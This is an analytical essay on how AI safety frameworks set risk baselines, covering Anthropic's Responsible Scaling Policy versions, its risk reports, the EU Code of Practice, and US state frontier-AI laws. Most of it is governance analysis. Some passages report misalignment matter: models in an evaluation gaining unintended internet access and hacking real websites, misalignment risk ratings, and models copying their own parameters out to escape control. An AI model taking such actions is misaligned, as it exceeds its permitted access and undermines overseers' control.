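Anthropic has issued at least nine versions of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the baseline has changed with each major rewrite. In version 1, from September 2023, it compared models with what people could do without AI, for instance using search engines or textbooks. In version 2, from October 2024, it fixed the baseline at 2023. In version 3, from February 2026, it relies much less on that year and instead promises regular reports on overall risk.

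### From an extreme emergency to a competitor clause

Version 1 committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards their abilities required. It allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close. A rival company with weak safeguards would hardly have qualified. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would have consulted governments before loosening its restrictions.

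In version 2 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It assessed models before safeguards, against the 2023 baseline, so a competitor's later release could not make a new Claude model look harmless. But it also added a clause saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause, section 4.3, six months later.

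Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains the change from version 2 to version 3 as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic writes that it had promised to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description of version 2 is not quite right, because its competitor clause did take other developers into account.

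Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards for each dangerous ability. It plans to carry out the shorter list whatever anyone else does. The longer list contains the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not specify what this likelihood is compared with. If the comparison is with a world that lacks only this developer's model, the baseline includes every other company's models and changes over time.

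Anthropic's own plan for these weapons is firmer. The company will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous exchanges, which must stay at least as robust as the originals. Version 3.4 has no clause that lets the company weaken them because a competitor is careless, so in this respect the new policy is stricter than version 2.

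This is a dated baseline for safeguards, and it does not keep risk constant. Suppose the filters stop 99% of attempts, so that 100 of every 10,000 get through. A model that raises the success rate of those attempts from 2% to 4% adds two successes. A successor that raises it from 2% to 8% adds six, even though the filters are no weaker.

### The year 2023 in a footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for novel weapons at the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, without specifying a baseline year. Under version 3.3, from May 2026, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example of what "otherwise" means: "in a world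 with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

Without the date in the footnote, a competitor's model that could replace such a specialist would put Anthropic's next model below the threshold, because a team could use the competitor's model instead of recruiting anyone. But the year is only an example, as it is in OpenAI's test for which abilities to track.

Anthropic's baseline includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline does not. The difference is probably small for biology, since OpenAI's trial found only modest gains from GPT-4 on written plans.

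In 2026 Anthropic kept its 2023 baseline but changed the threshold it measures from that baseline. In June the company judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The February threshold covered models that could "significantly help" such actors, so it would have been hard to argue that Mythos 5 fell below it. The May threshold also requires that the model substitute for a rare specialist. But it is wider in one respect, because it covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while the February threshold covered only weapons that could do far more.

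thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks at that route alone. His wider complaint is that thresholds have stopped working as commitments. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects the opposite, that a company would add protections to an obviously risky model that had not technically crossed the line. He would allow companies to relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so while a decision is pending.

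### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research more than its weapons thresholds. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, had one threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. It kept much of the attached duty to argue that a misaligned model would not cause a disaster, but moved it to a separate heading on sabotage.

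Version 3.0 kept a threshold for acceleration, which a model would now cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Like OpenAI's 2024 baseline, this is a dated snapshot of the speed of progress. Some readers took the threshold to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI improves.

In July the company replaced the dates. Under version 3.4, its models cross the threshold if they could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that still greater acceleration seems likely. The doubled speed has to be measured against two things:

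- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI
- the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models

Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. At double speed, the yearly increase would be 81-fold, not 18-fold.

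The change of baseline matters in cases that are quite likely to arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI improved by 10 points a year on some index between 2018 and 2024, and that the fastest three generations without much help from AI improved by 15. Suppose also that automation explains any speed-up.

| Actual pace | Pace expected without AI | Version 3.0 (20 or more) | Version 3.4 (30 or more, and twice the expected pace) |
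|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | crossed | crossed |
| 22 | 10 | crossed | not crossed |
| 15 | 5 | not crossed | not crossed |

In the last row, progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it once was. Anthropic addressed this case in July and decided that it would not count, because the trend may simply continue if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up. That is sensible if the only danger is runaway acceleration. But such a company gets two-thirds of its progress from AI, and if the other factors ease, for example when a chip shortage ends, its pace could jump before anybody has prepared for it.

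Version 3.4 also leaves Anthropic to decide when AI's contributions became significant. If Anthropic counted 2025 as a year without significant AI contributions, that year's rapid progress could become part of the baseline. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic has the same weakness, because its comparison period runs to October 2025. Anthropic admits in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

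### What competitors can change now

Under the competitor clause in version 2, a competitor's carelessness could justify weaker safeguards. Appendix A of version 3.4 instead describes three situations in which competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to do more.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
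| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying as needed |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" |

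In this appendix, "highly capable" refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not have to delay anything under the appendix for a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist unless the model also crossed that threshold. The company has rewritten the threshold twice since February.

The conditions also leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Drift does the most damage in this situation.

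Williams and colleagues showed how hard it is for a company to judge a competitor's models and safeguards. Under OpenAI's section 4.3, the company must confirm that a competitor is careless before lowering its own safeguards, so it keeps them if it cannot tell. Anthropic must delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty leaves it free to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but does not commit to doing so.

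### One rating for two kinds of risk

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. The first was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. For each danger, it assesses the marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems. It also assesses the "absolute" risk, which Anthropic defines as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

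Anthropic's "absolute" risk figure is calculated as if every AI company were as careful as Anthropic, so it isn't absolute risk in the usual sense of the total the public faces. Suppose that Anthropic and three equally careful companies each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of some catastrophe, and a fifth company adds 3 points. Together they add about 3.4 points. Anthropic's marginal figure is 0.1 points, and its "absolute" figure is 0.5 points because it counts all five companies as adding 0.1 each.

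A company can't use the definition to excuse its own risk by pointing to a careless competitor, because the competitor's conduct isn't counted. The definition also adds up the contributions of similar companies, which a marginal figure leaves out. It is a good test of whether Anthropic's practices would be tolerable if everyone followed them, but it doesn't estimate total risk.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and applied the same words to both assessments. Its reasoning depended mostly on safeguards:

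- Its weaker models could not help an attacker much, even without strict protections.
- Filters guarded its stronger models. An untrained attacker would probably need help over weeks or months, and so would need a jailbreak that worked on many questions without making the answers much worse.
- Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known jailbreak of this kind since it introduced the filters in May 2025, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately.
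- It considered other routes unlikely, such as buying a secret jailbreak, stealing a model or exploiting a trusted customer's exemption from the filters.

The no-AI control group plays only a small part in this case. Anthropic did not repeat the Claude Opus 4 trial with Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the older results instead. It keeps these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it is less obvious which safeguards they need. Any model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's gets the stricter protections automatically, even if more capable models have since appeared. In practice, this makes Opus 4 the reference point for known weapons.

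Readers learn little about the gap between the two assessments because both have the same rating. In the example above, the industry-wide figure is five times the marginal one. Either Anthropic thinks the difference is small or its categories are wide enough to contain both figures, and outsiders can't tell which without numbers.

For novel weapons the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", again for both assessments. Anthropic relied on the limits of its models' abilities. In a trial, experts using Opus 4.6 made 5.6 critical failures on average when writing a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the company treats 1.8 or more as grounds for ruling the danger out. It had not extended its strongest filters to this threat, because they could also obstruct useful research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to very low would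 do society more good than harm.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts in ways a reasonable and fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic repeated the rating in a later system card and attributed it to greater uncertainty after those incidents.

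The reasoning, as thezvi describes it, begins with a sum over three kinds of misalignment: the kind Anthropic knows about, severe misalignment it has missed that appears in most situations, and severe misalignment it has missed that appears only in certain ones. In symbols:

risk = Σ (p × h × u)

For each kind, p is the probability that it exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Anthropic argues that all three are small, partly because its models are bad at acting covertly. This argument would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because the argument might be wrong.

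thezvi accepts the formula, which is true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He agrees that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now. But if Anthropic had overlooked misalignment that appeared in most situations, he argues, its safeguards would be unlikely to catch it, so u should be high exactly where Anthropic calls the harm somewhat likely to be mitigated. He also doubts that the company would notice. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic discovered this only in a review that followed similar events at OpenAI.

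The report also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This went on for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company downgraded its February verdict on itself. The February report, which came out during that period, had listed the users who were exempt from the filters: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, government customers with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The public list did not include the contractors, although Anthropic had redacted part of the passage.

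Very few of those contractors probably wanted a weapon, so the extra risk may have been small. But the February rating depended on the filters being in place, and readers of the public report could not have known about such a large gap. An overall risk estimate can miss problems that a test of a single model would not cover.

Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Axios reported that the company does not plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing development broadly. Under the policy, the next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

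### Whether publishing the risk can limit it

Version 3.4 of the policy is not an absolute cap, because it sets neither a limit on risk nor a consequence for exceeding one. Anthropic must say how high it thinks the risk is, and must acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own marginal contribution is small, but no risk rating obliges it to stop.

If Anthropic found that AI systems like its own posed a high risk across the industry, and justified continuing partly by arguing that it added little to that risk, it would have to publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It would also have to describe the benefits of continuing and report what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small contribution played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,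 an independent body that appoints some of the directors, would have to approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Read literally, this requirement would let a company skip the additional approval if it accepted a high risk because of the benefits and didn't mention its competitors. In February Anthropic justified its development with a cost-benefit test, which it found its work passed because the risks were low. It described the benefits mainly as things it can do only as a leading AI company, such as making safety practices cheaper and advising governments. It added that this part of the case "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise".

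That could bring back baseline drift in another way. A careful company at the frontier is more valuable when the other companies are more dangerous, so each careless release by a competitor would increase the benefit of Anthropic's staying at the frontier and the amount of risk that benefit could justify.

Verbal ratings also make a limit harder to apply. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%. A rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would change the rating, but a ninefold rise from 0.11% to 0.99% would not. Anthropic could give ranges instead, even wide ones, so that readers could at least see whether the estimates in two reports overlapped.

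In its June policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI". It proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months as a record for governments and outside evaluators.

The reports already have some effect of that kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about automated research. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and they can object. thezvi began as a sceptic and now credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld. The August rating also rose, against Anthropic's commercial interest.

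Outside review is mostly optional, however. Anthropic has to arrange it only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reviewer would need. The Trust can request a review at any other time but did not do so for the August report. A regulator could attach a limit to what Anthropic publishes, and a later section covers proposed numerical limits.

### Pausing alone

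Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one company stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on leading models and to influence the rest. Anthropic concludes that the world could end up less safe than if the company had carried on.

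To see when this is true of misuse, suppose that three companies have equal market shares and that each company's risk is proportional to the use of its models. The careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk and the other two add 3 each, for a total of 7. If the careful company withdraws its models and its users give up AI, the total falls to 6. If all of them move to the other two companies, the total rises to 9. If a third of them move, the total stays at 7, so the argument holds when more than a third do.

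But this describes a company that withdraws its products. In versions 1 and 2, Anthropic mainly promised not to train or release new models without adequate safeguards. During a pause it could have kept selling its existing models, and users would have left gradually as competitors improved. It would probably lose some users in a pause of a few months and many more in a longer one.

Anthropic's own February report weakens the argument further. It lists ways the company may speed up its competitors, who can train their models on Claude's answers, infer methods from studying its models, and attract investors because Anthropic's success shows that AI is profitable. If that is right, a pause by Anthropic would also slow the others somewhat. Anthropic thinks it is not obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk, since it may also help democracies keep their lead. But the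 drawbacks of a pause look smaller if competitors would slow down too.

Anthropic may also have changed its commitment too early. It described a world in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". Version 2 already had a clause for a competitor that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, so the company could have kept its promise and used the clause when it was needed. Anthropic's reply is that the situation looked likely enough to prepare for, and there is some merit in changing a commitment openly in advance instead of breaking it under pressure.

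thezvi disagrees about what a commitment is for. The original idea was to agree in advance that if a certain thing happened, the company would take a certain step. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it should not. He accepts that this would sometimes mean bearing real costs for a rule that had come to look foolish. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made what seem to be good decisions about releases so far, given what they knew, which is an argument for their judgement but not for relying on it.

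Any leading developer can use Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would achieve little. If three companies all reason this way, none pauses, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic recognises this and says the best solution is for third parties to govern all the leading developers, with some effort to spare smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Until then, it offers the promises in Appendix A.

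Anthropic could strengthen those promises without putting itself at a disadvantage by agreeing to pause whenever its main competitors did so on terms that each could check. Its promise to match careful competitors comes close to this, but it applies only once all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and by then a pause would be much less necessary. OpenAI's pause in late 2026 would not have required Anthropic to do anything under Appendix A.

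## Reference points in EU and US state rules

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their baselines whenever they publish a new policy. Public rules are harder to change, and since 2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules on advanced AI that include a reference point. The EU rules let companies compare a new model with other models. The state rules compare the information a model gives people with what they could find without the model.

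The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

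### Each company sets its own limit

A company that signs the Code has to write down how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of ability for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case its tests have missed some abilities or users get round its safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

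The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk and no baseline. A company could define its risk tiers relative to a past year, as OpenAI does with 2021 for biological and chemical weapons, or relative to the best model on the market. It would have to justify how that choice keeps risk acceptable. The Code's description of weapons risk allows either baseline, because it refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" without naming a comparison. If a competitor's model has already lowered the barriers, a company could argue that its own model lowers them no further.

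A tier that describes what a model can do, without comparing it with anything, does not drift. The company could still change the tier, but it would have to record how and why in a changelog. This is stricter than what companies had volunteered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies it covered scores below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

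Even a fixed risk tier limits only one model at a time. Each company judges the risks "stemming from the model", so nobody has to add up the risk from ten models made by ten companies.

### Comparison with a safe reference model

The Code reduces outside scrutiny for a model that is no riskier than a suitable earlier one. The earlier model is called a safe reference model. It can serve as a reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

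- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report filed with the EU's AI Office.
- The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The date in the first condition lets older models serve as references without a full assessment. Newer models can also become references by completing a full assessment, so the set of references grows and is not a dated snapshot.

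The visibility condition rules out most comparisons with competitors' closed models. The Code assumes that a company has enough visibility into its own models, and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. An open-weight model might qualify, but the parameters alone are probably not enough, because the company also needs to know about the model's safeguards and perhaps its training data.

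Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether the Code allows companies to judge safety risks relative to competitors, although one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter. The reference-model provisions do not forbid such comparisons. But they would make a competitor's weak safeguards a reason to doubt that its model is a safe reference, whereas OpenAI's section 4.3 makes them a reason to relax one's own safeguards.

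A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than its reference model if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The last condition covers safeguards, so a company cannot cite an older model with strict filters and then release the new one without them.

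The Code provides for two adjustments with opposite effects. A company may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, but it must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the comparison. For example, disregarding two points on a benchmark would let a slightly better model pass, while subtracting two points as a margin would make a model that exactly matches its reference fail. The Code does not specify the size of either adjustment.

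A company that can show its model is similarly safe does not need independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release. It also does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk it has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. It still has to assess the model itself, judge the risks acceptable, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

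If the reference loses its status, for instance because it turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or do everything it skipped. This is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months. Even during those six months, the company has to act if it no longer finds the newer model's risks acceptable. A serious incident involving the reference is also a reason to update the newer model's report within a "reasonable amount of time".

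### A chain of models

The Code does not state whether a model excused by comparison with a reference model can itself become a reference. Suppose a company's model A was on the market in June 2025 and scores 40 on a quick biology benchmark. Each later model scores two points more than the last, and the company treats two points as a minor increase.

| Model | Score | If excused models can be references | If they cannot |
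|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Reference because of its date | Reference because of its date |
| B | 42 | Excused by comparison with A | Excused by comparison with A |
| C | 44 | Excused by comparison with B | Outside evaluation, then a reference |
| D | 46 | Excused by comparison with C | Excused by comparison with C |
| E | 48 | Excused by comparison with D | Outside evaluation, then a reference |
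| F | 50 | Excused by comparison with E | Excused by comparison with E |

If excused models can be references, the score rises by ten points without independent evaluators having to test a model. Otherwise, evaluators test C and E.

The wording favours the stricter reading. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the "full" assessment, and the Code describes an excused model as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of it. A company could reply that the evaluation rules themselves contain the exemption from outside evaluation, so an excused model has completed everything required of it. But the Code also instructs signatories to read every provision in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which weakens this reply.

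Under either reading, the baseline rises from 40 to at least 48 because the Code allows minor increases. Under the stricter reading, it can rise only after outsiders have tested the model that raises it.

The drift affects scrutiny more than it affects permitted risk, because the company's acceptance criteria apply to every model in the chain. If the company had set a tier at a score of 47, E and F would need that tier's safeguards under both readings. But if it had defined its tiers relative to its previous models, no model in the chain would trigger one.

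The looser reading would also let a problem with one model affect all the later ones. If A turned out to be unsafe, B would lose its reference, C's comparison with B would then be in doubt, and so on up to F. The company might have to find evaluators for five models within about six months. On the stricter reading, only B depends on A.

### Security and open-weight models

The Code's security duties protect a model's parameters against theft, leaks and insiders. A model is exempt from all of them if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

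This is a post-AI baseline with no date. It rises with each stronger open-weight release and can't fall. The open model does not need to have passed any assessment, because even a dangerous one makes stealing a weaker model less useful. If Mozilla's estimate of how quickly open models catch up is right, the requirement to protect a leading closed model from theft could end less than half a year after its release.

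The exemption works well for general ability but less well for particular dangers. The Code does not specify which capabilities count, so a company might claim the exemption for a model that is worse than an open one at most things but better at biology. The instructions on interpretation suggest that the comparison should be based on the relevant dangerous ability.

The exemption is also hard to justify for models that might escape. The security measures include isolating a model so that it can't copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. An escaped model adds to the danger even if a more capable one is available to download. Williams and colleagues make this argument about loss of control generally. An exempt company would still have to judge that risk acceptable under its own criteria, which might require some of the same measures.

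### The non-AI baseline in state law

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The law excludes the risk from information that a model gives out if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are AI models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

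Suppose a dangerous procedure has 30 steps. Textbooks and papers explain 24 of them, existing chatbots explain four more, and a new model explains all 30. Against a post-AI baseline, the new model adds two steps. Under California's wording, all six steps missing from the textbooks and papers count towards its risk. Those six will also count towards the risk of the next developer's model, however many chatbots explain them by then.

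The baseline has no date, so it works more like a new no-AI control group than like OpenAI's 2021 toolkit. If a journal publishes three of the six steps next year, only the other three will still count.

Without a date, the baseline can also come to include AI-generated information. If somebody asks a chatbot for one of the missing steps and posts the answer on a public website, a developer could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model, while a prosecutor could argue that the chatbot is still the source. The exclusion does not settle this, and developers may be unable to tell where the information on a web page came from. A cut-off date for web pages would solve the problem but would also exclude later publications by people.

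The baseline can also include other AI systems. A model trained only on protein data is probably not a foundation model, so if it is public, its answers could count as an ordinary public source.

The exclusion covers only information. Uplift is broader, because AI can also help people by selecting, explaining and adapting what is already public. A model that recites a textbook falls within the exclusion, but one that diagnoses why a novice's experiment failed may not, even if every fact it uses is public. No textbook offers that help in a similar form. The exclusion is irrelevant to a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself or escapes control, because the danger comes from the model's own actions.

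New York and Illinois have equivalent exclusions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page shows an Assembly bill to rewrite the state's earlier law, with an exclusion worded the same as California's. The amendment that became law was Senate Bill S8828, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same words in the version that passed its first chamber. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the exclusions in all three laws as the same.

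Summaries can omit the reference to foundation models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering information that is "already publicly available", and California Legislature staff summarised it in similar terms when lawmakers added it to SB 53 by amendment. Under the actual wording, an open-weight model's answers do not count as public information for the baseline, though a developer that relied on these summaries might think they do.

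### What the state laws require

California's baseline determines which risks developers have to discuss, but it does not limit those risks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans and only required them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The final law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

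A company can therefore comply while setting its own thresholds relative to its competitors' models. The baseline may matter most in what the company tells the public. The New York bill and the Illinois act forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that announced "no catastrophic risk" because rival chatbots gave the same dangerous answers would be using the wrong baseline.

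The New York bill preserves a large developer's right to argue, after harm has occurred, that another person, company or factor may be responsible. The developer could point to competitors' models, although those models' answers do not count when it assesses the risk beforehand.

### Costs for late and small developers

The EU's reference models favour established companies. In the chain above, on the stricter reading, a company that already has model A needs outside evaluations for two of its next five models. A new company with no older model that releases five models with the same scores, from 42 to 50, needs three evaluations, for its first, third and fifth models. The extra evaluation is a modest cost for a large company but may be a heavy one for a start-up.

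The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and gives a public call of the same length as an example of how to look for evaluators, so doing one after the other takes about eight weeks. If a company finds no evaluators, it can go ahead but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A late developer's model may be well behind the frontier and so quite likely to be similarly safe, but the developer can't prove this without enough information about another developer's model. A well-documented open-weight model that had passed a full assessment could serve as a common reference for small companies. Until such a model exists, the Code offers these companies more limited relief, such as less detailed reports and possible help from the AI Office with outside evaluations.

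The AI Act defines the abilities that create systemic risk as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models' abilities. This reference point moves as the frontier advances, so a model as good as the best of 2025 could later fall outside the definition, although the Act separately presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualify. The definition could therefore relieve companies that follow at a distance of the systemic-risk obligations, while the models they release may still be dangerous.

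The state baseline burdens a newcomer no more than an established company, because anyone can search public sources and nobody needs a reference model. The states also exempt small companies from most of the work. The New York and Illinois texts cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish risk assessments. Smaller developers of such models still have to publish basic information and report serious safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York text does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models.

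Revenue doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded start-up with few customers could release a highly capable open-weight model without publishing a risk assessment. California's lawmakers amended SB 53 to raise its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and drop a requirement for independent audits.

### Guidance and enforcement

METR (2025) published an unofficial template to help companies write a framework that meets the EU Code. The template has a section on similarly safe or safer models. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework.

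New York and Illinois cannot yet have tested their exclusions, because both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. California can also fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

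From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to report on whether they have substantially complied with the state's requirements, including the requirement to follow their own frameworks. Auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, so they could check whether a company has counted other chatbots' answers as public information when assessing catastrophic risk.

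## Absolute caps on AI risk and how to divide them

Neither the EU's Code nor the American state laws cap the total risk from all models. Since 2024 researchers have proposed numerical limits on AI risk, mostly by borrowing from industries that have used them for decades.

### Proposals for a number

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Koessler and colleagues found such limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable limits range across industries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year,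 so copying another industry's limit would not settle the right figure for AI.

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should adopt risk thresholds anyway. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't look at a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Measuring risk in deaths or dollars also lets the company use the same unit for biology and cybersecurity, whereas capability thresholds in the two fields may allow very different amounts of risk.

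But they advise against letting risk estimates decide releases, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Instead, they want a company to choose a risk limit, model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. The company would use that level to help set its capability threshold. Releases would then depend mainly on tests of ability, which are much more reliable than estimates of risk.

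In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call the cap a risk tolerance, meaning the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. They prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Their examples include a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, and a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage. These figures are illustrations, and the first is high, since a 10% chance each year means about a 65% chance over ten years.

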